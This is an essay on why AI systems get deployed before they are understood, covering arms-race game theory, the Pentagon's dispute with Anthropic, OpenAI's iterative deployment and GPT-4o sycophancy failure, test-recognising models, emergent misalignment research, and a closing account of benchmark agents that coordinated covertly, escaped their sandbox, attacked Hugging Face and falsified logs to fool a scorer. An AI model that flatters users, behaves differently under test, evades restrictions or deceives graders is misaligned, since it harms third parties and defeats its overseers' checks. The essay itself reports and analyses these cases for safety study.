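If B waits, A gets 5 by deploying and 4 by waiting. If B deploys, A gets 2 by deploying and 0 by waiting. A therefore does better to deploy whatever B does, and B reasons the same way. Both deploy and get 2, although both would prefer that they both wait and get 4. This can happen even if neither state is aggressive.

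Verification could change the result. Suppose inspectors discover a secret deployment with probability d, early enough for the other state to deploy as well, so that both get 2. Deploying secretly while the rival waits is then worth

5(1 − d) + 2d = 5 − 3d

This is less than 4 if d is above one-third. Two states that expect each other to wait then have no reason to cheat.

They still need some trust, since inspections don't help much against a rival that is certain to deploy. With d = 0.8, cheating on a waiting rival is worth 2.6, and waiting while the rival cheats is worth 1.6. If p is the probability that the rival waits, waiting is better when

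4p + 1.6(1 − p) > 2.6p + 2(1 − p)

which means p above about 22 per cent. Without inspections, waiting would be the worse choice at any p.

AI would be harder to inspect than missiles were. A satellite can photograph a missile silo, but a data centre looks the same from above whether people are using it to test a model or to plan an attack.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The demand for "any lawful use" led to an open conflict with Anthropic. The company had a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first frontier developer to deploy models on classified networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). It refused to let the government use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Amodei argued that current models weren't reliable enough for such weapons, so the dispute was partly about how poorly deep learning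 is understood.

On 27 February 2026 Trump and Hegseth announced that they would remove Anthropic from the government's supply chain. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified networks. On 3 March Hegseth formally found Anthropic to be a supply-chain risk, and his department ordered its products removed within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in defence work. Newsmax's *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026) reports that this was the first time the government had publicly taken this step against an American company, under laws meant to protect military systems from enemy sabotage.

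Hegseth had used two laws, and Anthropic challenged his use of both. In August a California court ruled that the first law didn't apply and that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for its public views, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second law, two to one.

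Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic could enforce its restrictions by training them into the model, so a critical defence system might "fail to engage". Judge Karen Henderson objected in her dissent that a contractor would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being officially labelled a security threat. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes both opinions. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government asked the full court on 18 November not to rehear the case.

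Katsas has a point, because a commander needs to know in advance what a system will do. Claude had refused some government requests, though Anthropic later resolved those problems. But Anthropic had stated its two limits openly, whereas nobody can list in advance the mistakes a poorly understood model will make. The department had already decided to tolerate imperfect alignment for the sake of speed when it treated possible refusals as an urgent danger.

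Other suppliers now have less reason to set limits. The government may be able to use the same law against any American company whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026). Anthropic's executives had said the designation could cost billions of dollars, but its share sale in November succeeded. A small company that depended on defence contracts could hardly have afforded to refuse.

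### Does China want the same prize?

Some critics consider the race partly rhetoric, because the AI Plus targets measure how widely people use AI and none requires China to build the most capable model first. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries have historically gained most from technologies such as electricity by spreading them through the whole economy, which depended more on training many ordinary engineers than on inventing them first.

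If Ding is right, a few months' lead at the frontier matters less than American officials suggest. But his argument doesn't favour waiting. A country that wants AI in every factory and hospital will deploy it more widely than one that keeps its best models for the army, and may not understand it any better. American officials also want wide adoption, so the American and Chinese strategies are more alike than the speeches suggest. The critics also can't show that China has no interest in the frontier, since Chinese companies keep releasing models close to it.

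Trump's claims don't fit well with a fear of falling behind. In September he told reporters that the United States led China by at least a year, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. A wide lead should leave time for testing, as it does in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues. But Trump cited the lead as a reason not to open American technology to China, and said his country was "not going to be putting on brakes".

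### Unreliable weapons and short leads

Another criticism is that unreliable systems weaken an army, however quickly it gets them. In 2003 American Patriot missile batteries in Iraq shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The British inquiry found that the Patriot system had mistaken the Tornado for an enemy missile. Patriot followed rules that programmers had written, so investigators could work out which rules had contributed. This would be harder with a trained network.

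Even an accurate system can produce mostly false alarms when real targets are rare. Suppose a network examines 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 belong to the enemy. It finds 95 of those and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the other 9,900, which is 198 vehicles. About two-thirds of the vehicles it flags do not belong to the enemy. A soldier who has time to check each one may still find the network useful, but a commander who wants faster attacks will be tempted to skip the checks.

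In the security dilemma table, the payoff of 5 for deploying alone applies only if the system works. If it works with probability r and is otherwise worth nothing, deploying alone is worth 5r, which is less than the 4 from waiting together when r is below 80 per cent. A state that trusted its rival to wait would then wait too, even without inspections. Hegseth's priorities make most sense for systems that already work well, or in cases where an enemy would win before anyone finished testing.

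A lead may also bring little lasting advantage. The United States had the only atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, but the Soviet Union still took control of much of eastern Europe and then built its own bomb. Trump claims a lead of a year or more, which is short compared with the time an army usually needs to retrain its units and change its plans. Soldiers get a new model sooner under the 30-day rule, but they still have to learn when to trust it. This argument would be much weaker if automated AI research let the leading country pull further ahead.

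### Talks with China and an accord at home

In the autumn of 2026 the American and Chinese governments treated some AI risks as shared, though neither announced that it would delay any deployment. In September they agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold a dialogue in November. If AI agents from one country accidentally broke into the other's power grid, the first country's government could use the channel to say that it hadn't ordered an attack. But the investor Stephen Wu asked, in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, whether the two sides had defined an "incident" and who would answer the calls. In the same article Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

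Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for joint work on safety and for human control of the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day Bessent said both leaders had agreed that a person must be involved in any major military operation. He added that the competition for supremacy would continue.

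That agreement reflects a worry similar to the one behind Anthropic's refusal to supply fully autonomous weapons, but it covers less. It would apparently allow a drone to choose its own targets during an attack ordered by a general. Bessent also described no inspections, so d in the table stays close to zero.

At home, the administration chose a voluntary agreement over regulation. On 29 September Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his preferred name for AI. Anthropic signed despite the dispute. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, each company agreed to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check the controls, hire an outside auditor and report to an independent committee of its board. The accord doesn't name a common auditor or a single testing method.

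On 3 December, the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, the White House said (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). If they meet these deadlines, outside auditors will check controls that the companies had largely checked themselves. But the accord is not a law and does not include Chinese companies, so it gives the US and Chinese governments little new reason to expect restraint from each other.

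A military exercise could test whether slow deployment is the greater risk. The Pentagon could split similar units into two groups, give one the newest model and the other an older, thoroughly tested one, and have an opposing team try to deceive both. If the units with the newest model won no more often and picked more wrong targets, the 30-day rule would be hard to defend. The security dilemma is harder to test because the two states would first need a reliable way to check on each other. If they had one and still deployed just as fast, fear of the rival could not have been their main reason for speed.

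## The view that systems are best understood by deploying them

Profit, competition and military rivalry can all lead people to deploy a system before they understand it. OpenAI also gives a safety reason for doing so. It practises iterative deployment, releasing successive models to the public to learn from their use before stronger ones arrive. If OpenAI is right, a developer that waits to understand its models before releasing them loses one of the best ways to study them.

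### OpenAI's case

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* says the company no longer expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, to arrive in a single jump. When it expected that, it thought the best it could do was practise by treating weak systems as if they were dangerous, which is how it explains its decision in 2019 to hold back GPT-2, an early text generator. It now expects a series of systems, each somewhat more useful than the last, and thinks "deployment aids rather than opposes safety" because developers can learn from each system how to make the next one safe.

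One argument for deploying systems in order to understand them is that laboratory tests miss much of what people do with them. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives two examples. The developers of Microsoft's Bing chatbot apparently did not expect conversations of more than a few turns, but within weeks of its release users were having longer ones, in which it produced threats. Google seems never to have tried its Gemini image generator on historical figures, which users did within weeks of its release.

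Another argument is that society needs time to adapt. Sam Altman's 2023 essay for OpenAI, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, claims that a gradual transition lets people try the systems, adjust the economy and write rules while the stakes are still fairly low. If OpenAI had kept all its chatbots private until it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, schools, banks and courts would have had to deal with nearly four years of progress in one month.

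OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* compares AI with the car, which became broadly beneficial only because societies added protections such as seatbelts. The comparison also shows that a society can be slow to learn from use. Ford began selling the Model T in 1908, but American law did not require seatbelts in new cars until 1968, when more than 50,000 people a year were dying on the country's roads.

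The case for learning from deployment depends on each model resembling the one before. OpenAI concedes that lessons from earlier models are useful but not definitive for later ones, and Pachocki's account of the mathematics results suggests that a small fall in loss can produce abilities nobody forecast. Each release may also hasten the next. ChatGPT gave society early practice with chatbots, but it also pushed Google to launch its own, which left society less time to adapt.

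Iterative deployment is compatible with a good deal of caution. OpenAI accepts that some future models may be too risky for general release, and says it might then limit them to trusted users or release only tools that the model has developed. In The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, disputes the company's account of GPT-2. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, from the smallest version to the largest, which he says was already iterative deployment.

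### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of a developer learning from release is OpenAI's failed update to GPT-4o. The new version, released to ChatGPT users on 24 and 25 April 2025, was markedly sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as tailoring answers to please the person who judges them instead of making them better.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the failure to a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial in separate tests. One used the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT as an extra score in reinforcement learning. People tend to give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them, so training made such answers more likely. The company believes the changes together weakened the main score, which had limited sycophancy.

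The update did well in OpenAI's automatic tests and in an A/B test, in which the company gave a small group of users the new version and compared their ratings and behaviour with those of other users. Some of the staff who try out each model by hand said that it felt "slightly off", but they were more concerned about its tone than about sycophancy. None of the tests required before launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the favourable results, despite the testers' unease.

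ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first post on the episode, which Longterm Wiki preserves. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats an example from Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations about hunger pangs. ChatGPT's replies included "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew".

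By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had seen that something was wrong. That night it changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the metrics look good, add sycophancy to its required tests, give more weight to testers' impressions and announce even small updates. It also planned to let volunteers try some versions early.

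Within three days, users exposed a fault that OpenAI's tests had missed, but finding it did not require deployment to 500 million people. By 2023 researchers had published tests for sycophancy, such as asking a model to judge the same argument twice, once with a note that the user likes it. OpenAI's own rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy.

The A/B test is harder to reconcile with the view, because it was a small deployment and its results were misleading. Users in the test liked the model, but people like sycophantic models too easily. The full release revealed the problem only because some users found the flattery absurd and complained in public.

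OpenAI learned from deploying ChatGPT that many more people were asking it for deeply personal advice than a year earlier. It could hardly have learned this by testing the model in a laboratory, because this was a fact about the users.

### A model in which waiting pays

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study when society should hold back a promising technology in order to learn about its dangers. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster but may turn out to have very harmful uses. If it does, some of the sectors that have adopted it will be unable to switch back. The paper's example is schools, which might find it impossible to get rid of chatbots even after learning that chatbots harm pupils.

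Let μ be the current probability that the technology will prove disastrous, λ the rate at which the disaster would arrive if it is coming, and η the chance that a sector is then stuck. A planner who cares about everybody's welfare should let a sector switch when

extra output now > μ × λ × η × (the loss from being stuck, compared with having the old technology back)

Time makes this easier to satisfy, because every year without a disaster is mild evidence that none is coming. If the planner starts at μ₀, the probability after t years is

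μ(t) = μ₀e^(−λt) / (μ₀e^(−λt) + 1 − μ₀)

In their example, the initial probability of a disaster, μ₀, is 20 per cent, and a disaster, if there is one, takes 20 years to arrive on average. The probability falls to about 8 per cent after 20 years without one and 3 per cent after 40. The planner therefore begins deployment in the sectors where the possible damage is smallest and speeds it up as the probability falls.

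The best schedule is very slow, with full adoption taking about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6 per cent a year and the old one by 2, and almost 60 years if the new one improves by 3.8 per cent. By the paper's formula, the safest sectors would switch earlier with the faster-improving technology, after about 9 years instead of 18, but the riskiest would switch later. A more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and when its future benefits are enormous, a few years' delay loses little by comparison.

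Acemoglu and Lensman chose these numbers as illustrations and warn that nobody knows the true values. Their policy conclusion does not depend on the exact schedule. Firms that bear only part of the damage adopt the technology too early, and governments can improve the outcome by temporarily keeping it out of the most dangerous sectors while other sectors use it freely.

### What changes if only use reveals harm

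In this model, the good news arrives whether or not anyone uses the technology. The economist Joshua Gans objects to that assumption, which he calls "lab learning", in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024). He compares it with learning by doing, in which harm can show up only where people have adopted the system, so waiting a year without using it teaches them nothing about harm.

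In an example with invented numbers, a government is considering the effects of an AI tutor in its schools over two years. The tutor brings benefits worth 100 million euros a year, but there is a 35 per cent chance that it also damages pupils' learning, at a cost of 300 million euros a year. The schools can drop it at the end of the first year.

If the government adopts the tutor now, the expected result for the first year is 100 − 0.35 × 300 = −5 million. By the end of that year the government knows whether the tutor is harmful and keeps it only if it is harmless, so the expected result for the second year is 0.65 × 100 = 65 million. The expected total is 60 million.

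If the government waits, it gets nothing in the first year. If a year of research shows whether the tutor is harmful, the second year is worth 65 million, so waiting is slightly better than adopting. If the research doesn't show this, adopting still has an expected loss of 5 million, so the government declines again and ends up with nothing.

| How the government finds out | Adopt in year 1 | Wait until year 2 |
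|---|---|---|
| A year of research is enough | 60 | 65 |
| Only use in schools shows it | 60 | 0 |

(Expected value in millions of euros.)

Research that is good but imperfect may not be enough. If it detects a harmful tutor with probability r, waiting is worth 70r − 5 million, which exceeds 60 only when r is above about 93 per cent. But the result also depends on how bad the harm is. If the damage were 500 million a year instead of 300, adopting now would lose 10 million on average, and the government should wait whatever research can show. In general, with a yearly benefit b and damage d, adopting in order to learn is worthwhile when the chance of harm is below 2b/(b + d), which is 50 per cent for the original figures. (The January 2024 draft of Gans's paper has a minus sign in the denominator of the general formula, but its own algebra gives a plus.)

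Now suppose that harm can be discovered only through use and that schools can never drop the tutor once they adopt it. Adopting it everywhere has an expected loss of 5 million a year, or 10 million over the two years. A trial in half the schools does better if it has an even chance of exposing a harmful tutor in the first year. The expected loss in that year is 2.5 million. There is a 17.5 per cent chance that the trial reveals harm and leaves half the schools stuck with the tutor at a cost of 100 million, which lowers the expected value by 17.5 million. If the trial reveals no harm, the chance that the tutor is harmful falls to about 21 per cent and the remaining schools adopt it, which adds 30 million to the expected value. The trial is therefore worth 10 million, compared with nothing for waiting.

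This fits Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, which recommends small experiments over a pause. It also puts Gans closer to Acemoglu and Lensman than their opposing models suggest, since Acemoglu and Lensman list experiments in a few sectors as a subject for further work.

The right assumption depends on the harm. Gans accepts that laboratory tests work well for drugs and buildings, because the process being studied works much the same way outside the laboratory. They work less well when people change their behaviour in response. A new social media algorithm may look harmless in a short trial but change how people treat each other once everyone uses it. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of his argument, also lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers.

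Sycophancy was closer to the kind of problem that laboratory testing can find, since a test requiring little effort could have caught it. Help with building a biological weapon is too, because experts can ask a model for such help before release, and nobody would want to learn from public use that the model provides it. OpenAI follows this reasoning when it tests for such extreme risks before launch.

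### Whether AI is a normal technology

Both models treat fast adoption as something a government might have to prevent. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that adoption is fast where it matters most. They call AI a normal technology, meaning one like electricity or the internet. AI may transform the economy, but over decades, because companies have to build useful products from new methods and people then have to change how they work.

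Their main precedent is electricity, which had little visible effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Factories gained much from electricity only after their owners redesigned the buildings around production lines and learned to hire and organise workers differently.

They expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Of about 50 uses of statistical prediction for decisions about individuals, such as estimating the risk that someone will commit a crime, most relied on simple, decades-old methods. They attribute this largely to safety, and cite a tool from the software company Epic meant to warn hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor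 had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it had partly been predicting a diagnosis that someone had already made.

The example supports their claim that complex models are hard to validate, but not their claim that the difficulty keeps them out of dangerous settings. Hundreds of American hospitals had installed the tool before independent researchers published its failings in 2021.

For ordinary work, they point out that many people can use AI without using it for much of what they do. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, yet it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. The figures for 2026 are much larger, but neither the almost one billion users of general-purpose AI nor the twelvefold growth in Anthropic's large customers measures how much work people hand over. Anthropic and OpenAI together have annualised revenues of about 118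 billion dollars, if the report about OpenAI is correct. That is roughly 1 per cent of American wages, and some of the money comes from abroad. Since AI is cheaper than labour, this percentage understates how much work AI does, but such a small share is hard to reconcile with an economy that has already reorganised around AI.

The prediction about dangerous settings looks less accurate. The Pentagon's 30-day rule for new models is a plan and doesn't establish how models are actually used, but it shows that a government can choose to remove the constraints that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to slow deployment.

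*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a forum reply, accepts many of their points about reliability and slow adoption but objects that they use them to play down AI's impact. The objection is strongest for AI companies. A hospital has to fit a new model into old routines and wait for regulators, while an AI company can give the model to its own programmers on the day it finishes training. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's new code. The few thousand people working this way barely affect national statistics, but they are using the newest models for some of the most consequential work.

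### When deployment teaches

OpenAI learned quickly from the GPT-4o update because the failures were frequent, visible, reversible and reported. Users soon saw sycophantic answers in ordinary conversations, whereas a fault in one conversation in ten million might have gone unseen for weeks. Users could recognise the flattery because it was crude, but a person with an eating disorder who asked for encouragement and received it might have seen no reason to complain.

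OpenAI could restore the old version of GPT-4o within a day because the model ran on the company's own computers. A company that publishes a model's weights can't recall the copies. Even with GPT-4o, restoring the old version couldn't undo what people had already done on the newer version's advice.

The rest of the field learned from the episode only because OpenAI explained it. In its first explanation, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said little more than that it had relied too much on short-term feedback. The programmer Simon Willison called that post relatively thin, but he later compared the longer account, published on 2 May, to the good reports that engineers write after a service breaks down (Willison, 2025). OpenAI had a strong reason to write the longer account, because its users already knew something had gone wrong.

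### Learning from internal deployment

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a similar lesson from a model the public had never used. Staff were trying out the model, which was built for long tasks, when it failed in ways that pre-deployment tests had not covered. The company paused access, built new tests from the incidents and began monitoring whole sequences of actions instead of judging each action separately. It then restored limited access. OpenAI found that improving the model on these tests made it behave more safely in later use.

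This is good evidence that internal use can teach a developer something, though it comes from the company itself. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, thezvi praises OpenAI for taking the model offline after it got round restrictions to finish its tasks, but asks what the company learned. Repeated deployment can work if a developer uses such incidents to find out why its models get round restrictions. But if it only blocks each new workaround, thezvi argues, the cause remains and becomes more dangerous as the models improve.

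Internal deployment meets some of the four conditions better than others. It involves far fewer people than public release, but long tasks partly make up for this. If each step has a 0.1 per cent chance of an unwanted action, independently of the others, a task of 10 steps has about a 1 per cent chance of including at least one, and a task of 1,000 steps about 63 per cent.

It is less certain that a company can see what its models do when staff use them. Staff are expert users and the company can log everything, but OpenAI's monitoring failed to flag its agents' break-in at the company Hugging Face that July. Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI told reporters that the AI tools investigators used to review such agents' records were "super, super unreliable" (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). He also said that companies often ran models in-house without the usual safeguards,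 and that the tests they publish may not match how the models are used internally.

By 18 November OpenAI had tightened its rules. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes separate stages for research, internal use and public release, with a safety review before a model moves from one to the next. The company now monitors every internal deployment in which a model can use tools, and acknowledges that its new requirements slow releases.

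A company can cut off its staff's access to a model even faster than it can withdraw a public product. But it can't undo what the model has already done to someone else's computers, and if the model helped train its successor, engineers may struggle to find every effect of a fault.

Reporting is the weakest condition, because outsiders can't complain about a model they have never seen. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. Six people from one of them, Apollo Research, will spend four months inside the company and check, among other claims, that models have not tried to subvert safeguards during internal use. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information from their reports, but may not ask them to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. They can publish what employees tell them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently.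 In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the agreements but says they fall short of Altman's promise to give assessors the same access as employees.

Assessors with good access could also test the general claim that understanding requires deployment. They could list every serious fault that a developer found only after putting a model to use, then ask a separate team that hasn't been told about these faults to examine the model with laboratory tests and small trials. If the team found most of the faults, developers could learn much of what they need before release. If it found few, Gans's assumption would be right for these systems, and waiting would teach little unless someone invented better tests.

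## What safety loses when a system is not understood

An engineer who can read the single weight in the flat-price network, w = 1.875, can predict the network's answer for a flat ten times larger than any in the test data. They know the network will never give a negative price, and that lowering w by 0.1 will lower the prediction for a flat of area 3 by 30,000 euros. Developers of language models, by contrast, can't predict how a model will behave outside the situations they have tested, rule out a fault that no test has triggered, or know what else will change when they repair one behaviour.

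When OpenAI added users' ratings to GPT-4o's training, the model became sycophantic. That fault was easy to see and undo. Being unable to explain a model's behavior matters more when a fault is rare, hidden or lastingly harmful, because the developer then has to find it before release. Simon and colleagues point out that it is also difficult for governments to regulate a technology that nobody can describe clearly.

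### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, independently of the others. It then passes n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who have seen n passes and no failures can ask how large p would have to be for such a clean record to have only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

This is the 3/n rule used in drug trials. The true failure rate may be far lower than 3/n, or zero, but the record alone can't show that.

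To show with 95 per cent confidence that a model fails less than once in a million conversations, testers need three million conversations without a failure. If one failure turns up, they need about 4.7 million in total. A person judging one conversation a minute would need about 25 years of full-time work to get through three million. An automatic judge is faster, but if it overlooks half the failures, the testers need six million conversations. Strictly speaking, they also have to start again whenever the developer changes the weights.

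Engineers who build software for aircraft and nuclear plants ran into this limit long ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system fails on average once in ten billion hours. Testers would wait about 1.14 million years to see one failure if they ran a single unit, and 114 years if they ran 10,000.

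Butler and Finelli also considered two ways round the problem. One is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 per cent after the first fix to 0.08 per cent after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last would take about 340,000 years.

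The other is to have separate teams write two versions of a program. If each version fails once in a thousand inputs, and the failures are independent, both fail together only once in a million. But both teams may mishandle the same difficult inputs, and Butler and Finelli conclude that nobody can justify assuming independence at such low failure rates. The same doubt applies when a developer uses one language model to check another. If the first model fails once in a thousand inputs, and the checker misses a tenth of those failures instead of a thousandth, one input in 10,000 produces an undetected failure.

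Littlewood agrees in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the levels of reliability engineers can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest". *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, yet recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

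Unlike aircraft engineers, developers of language models can run a million copies of a model at once. At that scale, ten billion hours of testing would take a little over a year. But they can't copy the people who will use the model, so they have to invent the test conversations or reuse old ones, and the bound covers only conversations of the kind they tried.

### Models that recognise tests

The rule also assumes that the system behaves the same way in tests as in use. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that software in about 11 million diesel cars might recognise a laboratory emissions test and run the engine more cleanly during it. The laboratory results were good, and American researchers discovered the excess pollution by measuring emissions on the road.

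Nobody has to program a language model to do something similar, because test conversations often differ from real ones in ways that training can pick up. Suppose a model recognises a share a of its tests and always behaves well in those. Only the remaining tests are informative, and the bound becomes

3/[(1 − a)n]

If the model recognises 90 per cent of three million tests as tests, testers can conclude from a clean record only that it fails less than once in 100,000 conversations. If it recognises them all, they can conclude nothing about its behaviour in use. Testers usually don't know what share of the tests the model recognises.

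In September 2025 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote during tests that it was probably being tested. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising a test, some kinds of bad behaviour became more frequent.

### Emergent misalignment

A developer who changes one narrow behavior of a model would naturally test that behavior. In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues published an experiment in which such tests would have missed the most important change. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model further on a small set of chosen examples. The set contained 6,000 examples of insecure code, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026). Each example paired a request for programming help with an answer that contained a security flaw.

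The new model wrote insecure code, as expected. It also gave malicious answers to some questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model suggested violence as a quick way to make money and argued for wiping out humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

The model gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on eight selected questions, but 6 per cent of the time on 48 questions that the team had registered in advance. In a control experiment, the team trained the model on nearly identical flawed code, but with requests that presented it as material for a security course. That model showed little broad misalignment, so the cause must lie at least partly in the purpose that the requests implied.

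In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the effect and ruled out several simple explanations. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and the model became broadly misaligned each time. After training on bad car advice, it suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money. Training on correct advice in the same fields had no such effect, so further training alone isn't the cause. Models that had never had safety training also became misaligned, so the cause can't simply be that the bad examples removed that training.

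Wang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning, which gave the model no bad examples to copy. The model still became misaligned, which suggests that the wider pattern already existed in some form and training only had to strengthen it.

### Explanations for the effect

One explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its pretraining text, and that bad examples strengthen a malicious one. Wang and colleagues found an internal quantity in GPT-4o that they named the "toxic persona" feature. It was active in all the misaligned models they examined. Strengthening it made the original model give misaligned answers, and weakening it suppressed such answers in the misaligned models.

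Nadaf tested this idea on a smaller open model by identifying its persona-related activity before any harmful training. Blocking that activity during fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, while blocking an equally large random part changed nothing. Adding the activity to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 per cent of the time. This is strong evidence that the activity causes misaligned answers, though it comes from one model. However, blocking the activity also stopped the model from learning the narrow task it was being fine-tuned on.

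In the same study, when Nadaf fine-tuned this model on the insecure code, 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of its answers were misaligned. With the educational version, 4.5 to 8 per cent were. The educational control, which had made Betley's result so striking, therefore did not reduce misalignment here, perhaps because the effect is weak in a model of this size.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the origin of the persona. In four open models, they found that harmful fine-tuning strengthened features related to deception, manipulation and sarcasm, and they traced the influential features to web pages about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those pages did not reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on artificial questions and answers with the same content did. The persona may come from such pages, but they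 don't fully explain when training brings it out.

Another explanation is that gradient descent may find the broad change more easily than a change limited to code, an argument that *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) attributes to Soligo and colleagues. A third is that the model responds to the intent or context that the examples imply. Domingues and colleagues write that the question "remains contested", because each group has used its own models, data and tests, and no experiment has tested the explanations against each other.

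Some of the evidence may be less solid than it looked. *An Emergent Mirage (2026)* reports that a few good examples seemed to cure misaligned models almost at once, largely because of the length of the answers in the training data. After the researchers evened out the lengths, they could make the models misaligned and aligned again repeatedly. Domingues and colleagues applied eight measures, including deception and discrimination, to eight models and 13 training sets, and found that models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment often misbehaved in different ways.

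The disagreement matters in practice because a developer who doesn't know why a remedy works can't tell from a good general test score whether it has removed the fault. Wang and colleagues found that training on about 200 harmless examples was enough to suppress the misalignment from insecure code. But Dubiński and colleagues showed in 2026 that remedies such as later harmless training can hide misalignment from general tests while leaving it intact on prompts that resemble the original data.

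Researchers have made some progress towards predicting the effect. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning partly predicted how misaligned its answer would be afterwards. Such a method would be more useful if developers could also use it to check whether a new dataset was safe to train on.

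### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems. It used ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an AI agent must break into a given program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data as proof. OpenAI intended the agents to work alone, without access to the internet. It had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do.

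Many of the 898 tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Agents stuck on such tasks discovered that they could leave each other messages in a shared service for installing software, and they used that service to reach the internet. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them helped break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

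The best outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, worked at OpenAI for six days with a researcher from Redwood Research. They concluded that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents could already get the required data by cheating, but believed the scorer would also check how they had got it. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

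The investigators could reconstruct these events because they had about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and written reasoning. In them, agents acknowledged that the attack was outside their task and joined in anyway, often to help the others, though some refused. The records were incomplete, and about 7 per cent contained small passages that agents had falsified while testing ways to deceive the scorer.

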